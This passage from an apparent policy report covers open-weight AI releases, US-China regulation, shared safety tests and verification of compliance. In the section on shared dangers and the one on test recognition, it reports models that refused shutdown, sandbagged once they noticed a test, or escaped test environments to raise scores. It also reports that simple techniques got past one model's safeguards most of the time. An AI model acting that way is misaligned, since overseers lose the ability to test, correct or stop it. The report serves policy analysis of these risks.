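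The motives for releasing models openly may weaken. An investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses and relying on state investment and subsidised computing power. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A company that has gained enough users may prefer to start charging them, regardless of US policy.

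### What Beijing allows

Beijing can stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights. Webster concludes that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The congressional investigators attribute the releases to a deliberate policy, citing a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

Xi's July speech does not settle the matter, because he supported openness but also called for more awareness of risk and better measures against loss of control. Webster points out that the phrase "open source and openness" dates back to a 2017 Chinese AI plan, before large language models existed. He reads the speech as committing to both openness and security without deciding what to do when they conflict. In the passages Webster discusses, Xi did not present openness as a reply to the American order.

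Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to end open releases. The best models need expensive hardware to run at full capacity, and the authorities closely monitor the networks a dissident would need to reach many people. He thinks Beijing is more likely to end open releases because of a cyber threat to Chinese interests.

Other researchers expected this point to come soon. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) in early July that China might find models with risks like those of Mythos too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gave Dawn a similar prediction. The release of GLM-5.3 in August was an early test of these predictions, and Beijing allowed it.

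### Whether the released models are good enough

An open model can replace a restricted one for ordinary work long before it gives an attacker the same abilities. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, and similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. A programmer who lost access to Fable 5 in June could therefore do a lot with GLM-5.2, but it would not give an attacker the abilities of Mythos 5.

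Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, the test on Chrome flaws that the British and American institutes used in July. Kimi K3 scored 32% in CAISI's evaluation, which gave credit for intermediate steps, but it never completed an attack.

GLM-5.3 came much closer to matching a restricted model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws into a working attack on a particular type of computer. This took eight hours of model work and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40.

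Both results come from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the tests, also reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. It cites CAISI's separate finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, so the general conclusion does not depend on Anthropic alone.

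Mythos Preview dates from April, so the ability to build such attacks remained scarce for four to five months. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used the model during that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 largely ended the advantage of restricting Mythos Preview, but defenders had already made some use of that advantage.

Newer closed models remained well ahead. In the July joint tests, the strongest succeeded on nearly half of the Chrome flaws, while GLM-5.3 succeeded in about 12% of its attempts. The testers may have used different set-ups, so the comparison is rough.

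### The follower's choice, with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how a lockdown could change a follower's decision. Suppose the follower publishes a model if the adoption it gains is worth more than the revenue it loses plus the risk it creates. The numbers below are invented and have no units.

| Situation | Adoption gained | Revenue lost | Risk | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
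| The rival's models are widely available | 40 | 50 | 5 | −15 | Keep closed |
| The rival locks its models down | 70 | 50 | 5 | +15 | Publish |
| The lockdown continues and models become more dangerous | 70 | 50 | 30 | −10 | Keep closed |

In this example, the lockdown makes adoption more valuable, which leads the follower to open its models. The risk grows with capability, and the follower closes its models again once the risk exceeds 20.

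However, Chinese companies were already publishing their best models before June 2026, so the first row does not describe China in that period. Suppose instead that a chip shortage reduces the lost revenue to 30, because the company could not have served many paying customers anyway. The company then publishes even without a lockdown, since 40 − 30 − 5 = 5. A lockdown would still matter later, because it would raise the level of risk above which the company stops publishing from 10 to 40. The main effect of an American restriction might therefore be to prolong Chinese openness rather than to start it. The events of 2026 neither confirm nor rule out this weaker claim.

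The calculation also treats the company and its government as a single actor. The company gets the users and loses the revenue, but others bear most of the harm if somebody misuses the model. If the company ignores that harm, it will still publish in the last row, because 70 − 50 = 20, and only the government will have a reason to stop it.

### Whether the October draft is the last step

China's draft export controls of October 2026 at first seem to show a government closing its models because the risk has grown. The proposed ban on malicious-code technology fits that reading, and Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that it also concerns AI that is good at escaping closed test environments and copying itself.

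For most frontier models, though, the draft does not go that far, because new open-source releases could get automatic licences. It may even increase openness in the short run, if companies rush to release large models before the rules take effect. The draft's other aim, protecting Chinese industry, has little to do with the danger of misuse.

The draft's size threshold is also poorly matched to cyber risk. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, less than a sixth of the proposed two trillion. Size alone would not bring a similar model under control, though the model might still need a licence because of its place in a ranking or its skill at finding vulnerabilities.

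Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is showing that it can stop the flow of models but is not doing so now. This reading fits the draft better than the idea that China has already decided to close its models. Officials could later refuse licences to particular models, or make the automatic licence harder to get. Colville therefore asks whether the licence will be paperwork or a new means of control.

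### Whether to bar foreign open models

Foreign open models create a second problem for a government that restricts its own companies. If it lets people use these models, they may soon get the restricted ability from them, and domestic companies will have lost customers for little gain in safety. If it bans the models, its own businesses and researchers lose a cheap and useful tool, while criminals and foreign governments can keep using it.

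Existing American export controls do not stop Americans from downloading models made by Z.ai, a Chinese company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Cloud companies are one possible target, because many customers cannot run a very large model themselves. The Trump administration has considered making companies that host Chinese models legally responsible for their security, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that too much legal risk for the large cloud companies would drive start-ups to less trustworthy providers.

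### The American dispute of 2026

The Commerce Department had reportedly drafted rules against Chinese open models by the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the idea. Officials accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for such copying. Moonshot denied the accusation. AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to have affected Kimi K3, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026).

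Supporters of restrictions worry about dependence on Chinese models. The chairmen of the two House committees compare these models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI will be harder to remove, because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

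The comparison is only partly convincing. Beijing can withhold its next model, which would hurt an American company that had not kept up alternatives, but it cannot withdraw a model the company has already downloaded. This risk is a good reason to keep other suppliers, and perhaps to avoid Chinese models in critical systems, but a weaker reason to ban them everywhere.

The chairmen also point to attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The case shows that open models can help criminals, but an American ban on using DeepSeek would not have protected the Korean banks. It would not stop criminals in the United States either, since they can get a copy elsewhere.

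The committees also found that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary security tests miss. Uren calls this part of the case "a bit handwavy", because any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. DoorDash, one of the companies in the investigation, told the committees that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted. This precaution also protects against defects in American models.

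Many technology companies oppose a ban. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote that shutting American start-ups out of models available abroad would raise their costs and help established firms. Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others sent a similar letter two days later, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. Many signatories have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft offers such models through its cloud service.

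OpenAI and Anthropic face price competition from Chinese models. OpenAI later signed the start-ups' letter, but The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing the New York Times, says that both companies were privately lobbying for restrictions. Anthropic says publicly that it opposes a blanket ban on open models and wants measures against distillation by Chinese companies and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

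Opponents also cite the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face first tried a closed American model, but its guardrails misclassified the request as attempted hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then used the open model GLM-5.2 for the analysis. The example shows that defenders can benefit from an open model, but not how often they do compared with attackers.

Just Security proposes a compromise in which every capable model must pass the same safety tests before companies may offer it on the American market. This would be fairer than a ban based on nationality, and China already requires AI services to pass a review before they can serve the public. But such tests could not stop people from downloading weights abroad. Testers would also have to measure what an open model can do without its safeguards, because users can remove them.

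By late November 2026 the United States had not banned private use of Chinese models. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). An order made public in October barred DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. Reuters reported on 18 November that officials were considering requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

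In a report published on 20 November, the two committees urged Congress and the administration to ban Chinese models from all federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also proposed a national programme to give American developers of open models public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training. Uren thinks a good domestic alternative would do more than obstructing Chinese models. Such an alternative could reduce dependence on China, but it would not keep a dangerous capability scarce, because the weights of open American models can also be copied anywhere.

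### The encryption precedent

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1990s with strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government restricted exports because officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use encryption to hide their messages from American intelligence. For much of the decade, companies had to weaken the encryption in ordinary software to export it easily.

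While the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, foreign companies offered their own encryption products. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 such products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. An American company that obeyed the export rules could therefore lose a sale while the customer still got strong encryption elsewhere. The US government relaxed the controls substantially in January 2000.

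The count shows how foreign supply can undermine a national restriction, but not that the restriction created the supply. Demand for encryption was growing with the internet, so many of these products would probably have existed anyway. The foreign companies also didn't have to give their products away to compete, so the precedent provides little evidence about why a rival would publish model weights.

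Frontier AI also differs from encryption because training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which governments can restrict much more easily than mathematics. A small team could write strong encryption software from published research and run it on an ordinary computer. Once a developer publishes a frontier model's weights, however, the model spreads almost as easily as encryption software did.

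## What a shared standard would contain

Because published weights cross borders, a government that wants to keep a dangerous capability scarce needs other governments to act before release too. Governments could share a vocabulary, so that "loss of control" means the same thing in Beijing and Brussels. They could also run the same tests, set the same thresholds, and impose the same duties on a developer whose model crosses one. A threshold is of little use without an agreed test, and a test is of little use if officials disagree about the danger it measures. In 2026 governments shared some vocabulary and a few tests, but each jurisdiction still set its own thresholds and duties.

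### Dangers that official documents already share

China's broadest technical guide to AI risk is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026 by TC260, the committee that writes the country's national cybersecurity standards. TC260 warns that people with little skill can now launch complex cyberattacks, and that AI may improve itself faster than humans can foresee or control. It also describes models that refused to shut down, deliberately did worse once they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to raise their scores. The last of these behaviors closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face.

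The framework is guidance rather than law, but it matters because of who contributes to it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that influential government-linked technical bodies, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei had contributed to the previous edition.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet them, and its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, covers risk assessment, security and incident reporting. The code singles out four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. GCSP found almost the same four across different political systems.

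American documents are narrower. President Trump's June order concentrates on cybersecurity, though CAISI also tests models on biology. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* defines catastrophic outcomes in three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

Chinese official texts long contained less about weapons. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reported that a central-government white paper had linked AI to dual-use chemicals, apparently for the first time in such a document, but had not mentioned AI in its sections on biological and nuclear weapons. According to a later issue (2026), China's AI regulator had raised both biological risks and loss of control by September 2026. Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab have also written a framework under which developers test for extreme capabilities before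 release.

The Chinese list is also much longer than the American one. The South Korean news site OhmyNews (2026) reports that TC260 includes content that threatens national ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. TC260 also classes other countries' export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. The United States would not accept that entry, so a shared list would have to be short. The obvious candidates are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

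### A common vocabulary

Even governments that agree loss of control is dangerous would need to define it, because the term could cover anything from an agent that deletes the wrong file to one that nobody can switch off. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has proposed dividing it into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control, in order of increasing seriousness. Under a scheme like this, two governments could agree that something had gone wrong but still disagree about whether it was serious enough to report.

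Small differences in wording matter too. Google DeepMind uses two levels for weapons-related capabilities, "significant" harm and "severe" harm. The newsletter Frontier Risk objects in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company does not explain how the two levels differ in practice. Two governments working in translation will have more trouble distinguishing these terms if one company has trouble doing so in English.

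Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since October 2019. Each side has published three reports on AI terms, according to the Chinese edition of a CISS collection from June 2026. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, a participant in the talks, wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because each country could otherwise use the phrase to justify a different degree of machine autonomy, The Straits Times reported in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

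Governments also need a shared definition of an AI incident. TC260 has published guidelines for classifying and grading AI security incidents, though AI Safety in China notes that they do not explicitly address frontier risks. GCSP suggests that a "critical AI safety incident" could include the theft of model weights, an autonomous cyberattack that causes harm, the failure of biological safeguards, and deception that gets past safety measures. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly count. A model that deceived its testers without harming anyone might also count, but its developer would have a strong commercial reason to argue otherwise.

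A vocabulary is cheap, since neither country reveals a secret by defining a word. It also commits nobody to anything.

### Common tests

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is a working example of a common test, because British and American officials did not have to argue about whose number was right.

A wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes), is trying to make such work routine. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

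The network's early joint tests were mainly for learning how to test together. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes piloted a joint exercise on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, covering academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. In the next exercise, led by Singapore, testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past safeguards. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The testers also compared human judgments with those of a language model used as a grader, and found that the grader's reliability varied too.

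A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The institutes concentrated on problems of method, so the results don't reliably indicate how dangerous the models were. But the exercise is good evidence that institutes sharing a test have to agree on translations, the number of attempts, the tools an agent may use and who marks the answers, as well as on the questions.

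China is not a member of the network. It has its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose origins Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe in a Carnegie Endowment study. Chinese testers can follow the network's published methods but have no say in them.

Common tests also have to stay secret. If developers obtain the questions, they can train a model to answer or refuse them without making it safer in general. The American standards agency NIST launched a programme in July 2026 in which it holds the questions, runs the models and returns the scores, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Its first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, but the same design could let one government give another a model's score on a dangerous capability without revealing the questions.

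A chemistry test called DualChem also relies on unpublished questions. Scale AI developed it with CAISI, which has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Experts wrote 600 realistic questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. About 30 frontier models answered roughly half correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models often recognised that a question could be misused and answered it anyway, which a test of knowledge alone would not have shown.

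### Sharing tests without sharing dangerous knowledge

American officials have good reason not to send Beijing a detailed test of whether an AI model can help make biological weapons, since the questions alone could reveal which steps American experts consider difficult. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) sets out four ways cooperation between rivals can backfire. It can advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in jointly built software.

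Rival countries are probably best placed to work together on shared protocols and on ways to verify compliance. A protocol might set out how to isolate an AI agent during a test, how to record what it did and what to put in an incident report. Sharing these procedures makes accidents less likely without helping anyone build a weapon. Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities are riskier to share, because designing them draws on secrets from fields outside AI.

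There is a Cold War precedent for sharing a safety device with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the systems they protect. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, makes models more useful as well as safer.

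Cyber tests are probably easier to share than biological ones. Testers can build them from flaws that software companies have already fixed, but human biology can't be patched in the same way. Early exchanges would therefore best cover protocols and cyber tests based on old flaws, with biological results shared only as scores or broad grades. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, written by international researchers and published by Singapore AISI, includes secure evaluation infrastructure among its priorities, which would help with tests that are harder to share.

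### Models that recognise a test

A common test can also fail because the model detects that it is being tested. The International AI Safety Report (2026), written by more than 100 experts, found that some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. TC260 describes the same problem, so Chinese and Western experts already recognise it.

A model that builds a working attack in a test has shown that it can, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may be hiding it. Testers should therefore treat a dangerous-capability score as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, and a low score should never be enough on its own to lift a restriction.

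Shared tests could even make the problem worse. A model that recognises one institute's test and hides its abilities may still reveal them in another's, but if every institute accepts a single result, they all make the same mistake. A sensible standard would specify what testers measure and how they report it, but let institutes vary the tasks and keep some of them private.

Testers can also look beyond a model's final test results. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with continuing access while a model is in training. They could notice that a model was more capable earlier in training than its later test results suggested. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that no rule gives an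 outside evaluator a continuing role during development. Open weights also help, because testers can briefly retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities that ordinary tests may miss.

### Where to draw the line

Governments can base a threshold on what goes into a model, such as training compute, or on what the model can do. Compute is easier to know in advance, but capabilities are a more direct measure of the danger.

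The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, has proposed a standard based on both training compute and capabilities. According to GCSP, it would cover models trained with at least roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Governments would review the compute threshold as algorithms improve.

China may not see compute as the natural starting point for a shared standard. GCSP wrote in July that TC260's framework had a tier near 10²⁶ FLOP, but under the principles in the September edition, officials are to grade risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. OhmyNews reports that there are five grades. A small model that runs a power grid could therefore rank above a larger one that writes advertisements. This approach makes sense for regulating uses, but it is hard to apply to open weights because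 the developer cannot know where people will use them.

Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters, shows how far existing lines differ. Its training compute is unknown.

| Rule | Line | Would it catch Kimi K3? |
|---|---|---|
| China's October draft | 2 trillion parameters, among other tests | Yes by size, but weights published before the rules take effect are exempt |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Uncertain |
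| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Very probably not |

A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of the missing figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model learns from, and active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 used 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If Kimi K3 uses the same share of its parameters, about 90 billion, training it on the same amount of text would have taken about 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European line. Training it on 19 trillion tokens would have crossed that line. Reaching the Californian line would have taken about 185 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as Kimi K2 was trained on.

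This figure is only an estimate, because Moonshot could have changed the design and later rounds of training also count towards the total. But it is consistent with ChinaTalk's figures, in which the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The answer for Europe therefore depends on details that only Moonshot knows.

If Kimi K3 did cross the European threshold, the law would presume that it posed systemic risk. Moonshot would have to notify the European Commission and could try to rebut the presumption. Publishing the weights would not reduce Moonshot's obligations, because the Act's exemptions for open models exclude those with systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking account of its size and number of users. California has no similar power to designate individual models, and it reserves its heaviest duties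 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

None of these lines measures Kimi K3's capabilities, which matter most. The much smaller GLM-5.3 did better than Kimi K3 at attacking Chrome. Lines based on size also go out of date quickly. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. Compute or size is best used to choose which models to test, and the test results should determine what happens next. Smaller models would also need testing if their developers had reason to think they were unusually capable.

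### Red lines and graded responses

Researchers who fear a catastrophe often prefer red lines, limits that nobody may cross under any circumstances. Leading Western and Chinese scientists agreed on a set at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, as Silicon UK reported in *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. Their statement covered AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps to build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks on its own, or misleads its makers about any of these abilities. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, at two Beijing research institutes, argue that such lines are needed to stop threats to human existence before they arise.

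A red line is easy to explain and leaves less room for bargaining in a crisis. It works best when it forbids a specific act. Jiang, for example, would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Better technology is unlikely to make either act acceptable.

Capabilities are harder to fit into this scheme because they grow by degrees. Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), argues that AI changes too fast to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. He wants governments to define changes in risk and adjust their response as the risk rises, according to the South Korean news agency Newspim (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. CICIR has ties to China's Ministry of State Security, so his proposal may be a clue to official thinking. The two countries would need to agree on when autonomous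 behaviour becomes dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training, but they would not have to share core technology or model weights.

The invented scale below shows how this might work for cyber risk. It uses the 32-step attack on the simulated network as its test.

| Test result or event | Response |
|---|---|
| The model never completes the attack | Ordinary release |
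| It completes up to 3 attempts in 10 | Notify the other government and retest without safeguards |
| It completes more than 3 in 10 | Approved users only, no release of weights |
| It attacks a real system without permission | Stop the training or test and report it |

Kimi K3, which succeeded once in ten attempts, would fall in the second row, and the strongest closed models, which succeeded six or seven times, in the third. A single red line would have put Kimi K3 in the same category as models with no cyber ability if it were set at five successes, or in the same category as the strongest models if it were set at one.

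The weakness of a graded system is that governments could argue over every step, and the arguments would come when a popular or strategically valuable model was about to move up a grade. Liu's proposal also suits China in one respect, because it calls on American companies to lead in disclosing risks on the grounds that most of their frontier models are closed. Those companies do have more to disclose about models that outsiders cannot inspect, but Chinese companies also have unreleased models and accidents to disclose.

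Governments could combine a few absolute bans on acts with a graded scale for abilities, provided that they agree on the response to each grade before any model reaches it. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, for example, use yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for risks they consider intolerable.

### Duties after a threshold

Existing rules similarly require developers to report serious incidents, but the details differ. GCSP reports that New York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's code allows between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. A company could therefore face three deadlines for one serious incident, and a foreign government might not hear about it from any of these regulators.

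The voluntary American arrangement gives officials up to 30 days with a model before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the arrangements for testing hacking ability in early August. China's security assessment is compulsory but covers only services offered to its own public. The two countries could start by giving testers the same minimum time and requiring a report within 72 hours, without making their laws identical.

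### Separate gates built on common tests

Governments could use a common standard without a world regulator. Each could still decide for itself which models to admit, but base the decision on tests that the others recognise. MacCarthy (2026) proposes such a system in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*. A neutral technical body would set standards for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control, and approved auditors would test models against them. Models that passed would receive a certificate.

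Foreign open models are hard to cover because their developers may never apply for approval. MacCarthy would therefore require cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to make sure that a foreign open model had passed American tests before hosting it. China could adopt a similar system or accept the American results.

This could work better than a rule for millions of users, since only a few companies host most large models. Hugging Face also matters far beyond the United States. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper write in The Wire China that 41% of the models downloaded from it come from Chinese companies, although the site is banned in China. Requiring a certificate there would affect users in many countries that had no part in designing the test.

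Like the safety tests that Just Security proposes, the scheme would not stop people from downloading weights abroad, and it would require auditors to test each open model without its safeguards. Hosts would also need a way to recognise altered copies, since anyone could retrain a model that failed and upload the result under another name.

Loke and Casper warn that both governments will be tempted to use safety standards against each other. An American test that every Chinese model failed would look like a trade barrier, even if the failures were genuine. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Chinese officials would be more likely to accept such a finding if their own testers could reproduce it.

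This would be possible under mutual recognition, in which one country accepts results from the other's approved testers instead of repeating the tests. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab and chairs a Chinese working group on AI safety standards, called for work on such arrangements in March 2026. Open-weight models are the best place to begin. Loke and Casper point out that researchers anywhere can download and check them, so neither government has to trust the other's score. With a closed model, a foreign government can test only the version the developer offers, if it offers one at all, and cannot tell whether the company has kept back a more dangerous one.

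## How governments could check each other's compliance

Shared tests cover only the models that developers submit, so an agreement that limits what countries do with AI also needs verification. Inspectors have to look for different things depending on what the countries have agreed to.

### What each promise requires

A cap on training compute is the simplest limit to check. The country doing the checking needs to know where the large clusters of chips are and roughly how much computation they have done, but does not need to see the models.

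If governments promise to test powerful models before release, each needs to know that its rival released the same model that was tested, that the testers reported the results honestly, and that no untested model is in large-scale use. Testing the rival's public products establishes little of this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tests miss models that a company or an army uses internally, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and behave differently for them. Even full access would not settle what a model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) says that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

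A limit on research covers ideas and small experiments, so most of the evidence of compliance is in people's memories, notes and code. To check a promise to store weights securely, inspectors would want to know who can access the weights and what data can leave the building. They could also ask staff whether the company enforces the security rules that affect their daily work. Such evidence shows that a company takes precautions, but not that nobody has stolen a copy.

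Proving that something happened is also easier than proving that nothing else did. A company can document that it tested a particular model, but to show that it has no untested model, it must account for everything its large computers have done.

### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues wrote their study as a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, after interviewing 18 experts. In their scheme, each country first declares its large computing clusters and what it used them for. The other country, or an international body, then checks four claims:

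- The declared computing work happened as described.
- The models, data and code meet the agreed rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large piece of work.
- The country has no large clusters that it did not declare.

A country that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose inspectors would detect a breach of any of the first three claims 90% of the time, but a hidden cluster only 30% of the time. A well-informed cheat would build a hidden cluster, and better inspection of the declared sites would hardly change its chances of getting caught.

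The scheme covers work that needs thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it doesn't affect universities and small companies. But a dangerous model used on a small scale could also escape notice.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle check all four claims, so if one fails, another can back it up. They treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined government could get around them.

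| Method | What it can show | What the inspected country gives away | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Where new chips go | Location and size of data centres | Feasible with today's supply chain, but needs an agreement |
| Satellite images and power records | Where large sites are | Little from images, more from power records | Works today for large sites |
| On-site inspection | What equipment a site has, and signs of tampering | Layout, hardware and whatever inspectors happen to see | Established for nuclear and chemical treaties, proposed for AI |
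| Security features in chips | Which code, data and model a chip used | Little if the feature is secure, possibly everything if it is not | Early versions exist, but need much stronger security |
| Network taps | What data passed between chips | Samples of very sensitive data | Needs development |
| Power and other sensors | Roughly how much work the chips did | Patterns of use | Needs development |
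| Repeating part of the work | Whether a declared result is genuine | Model, data and code, inside a sealed facility | Needs development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Breaches that staff know about | Possibly trade secrets as well | Could start quickly, reliability uncertain |
| National intelligence | Whatever an agency can discover | Outside the inspected country's control | Works today, reliability uncertain |

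### Counting chips from factory to data centre

Chips are easier to count than algorithms or data because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements. They note that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips.

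Inspectors could record each AI chip as it leaves the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. Later, they could visit a random sample of chips to check that each is still at its recorded location. The inspected country would reveal the location and size of its data centres, which an enemy could use to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

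TSMC's dominance does not help with chips that China makes itself. Chinese factories would have to admit inspectors too, and Koopmanschap and Barten assume that any factory that inspectors cannot track would stop production. These terms would be hard to accept for a government that is building its own chip industry because Washington restricts foreign supplies.

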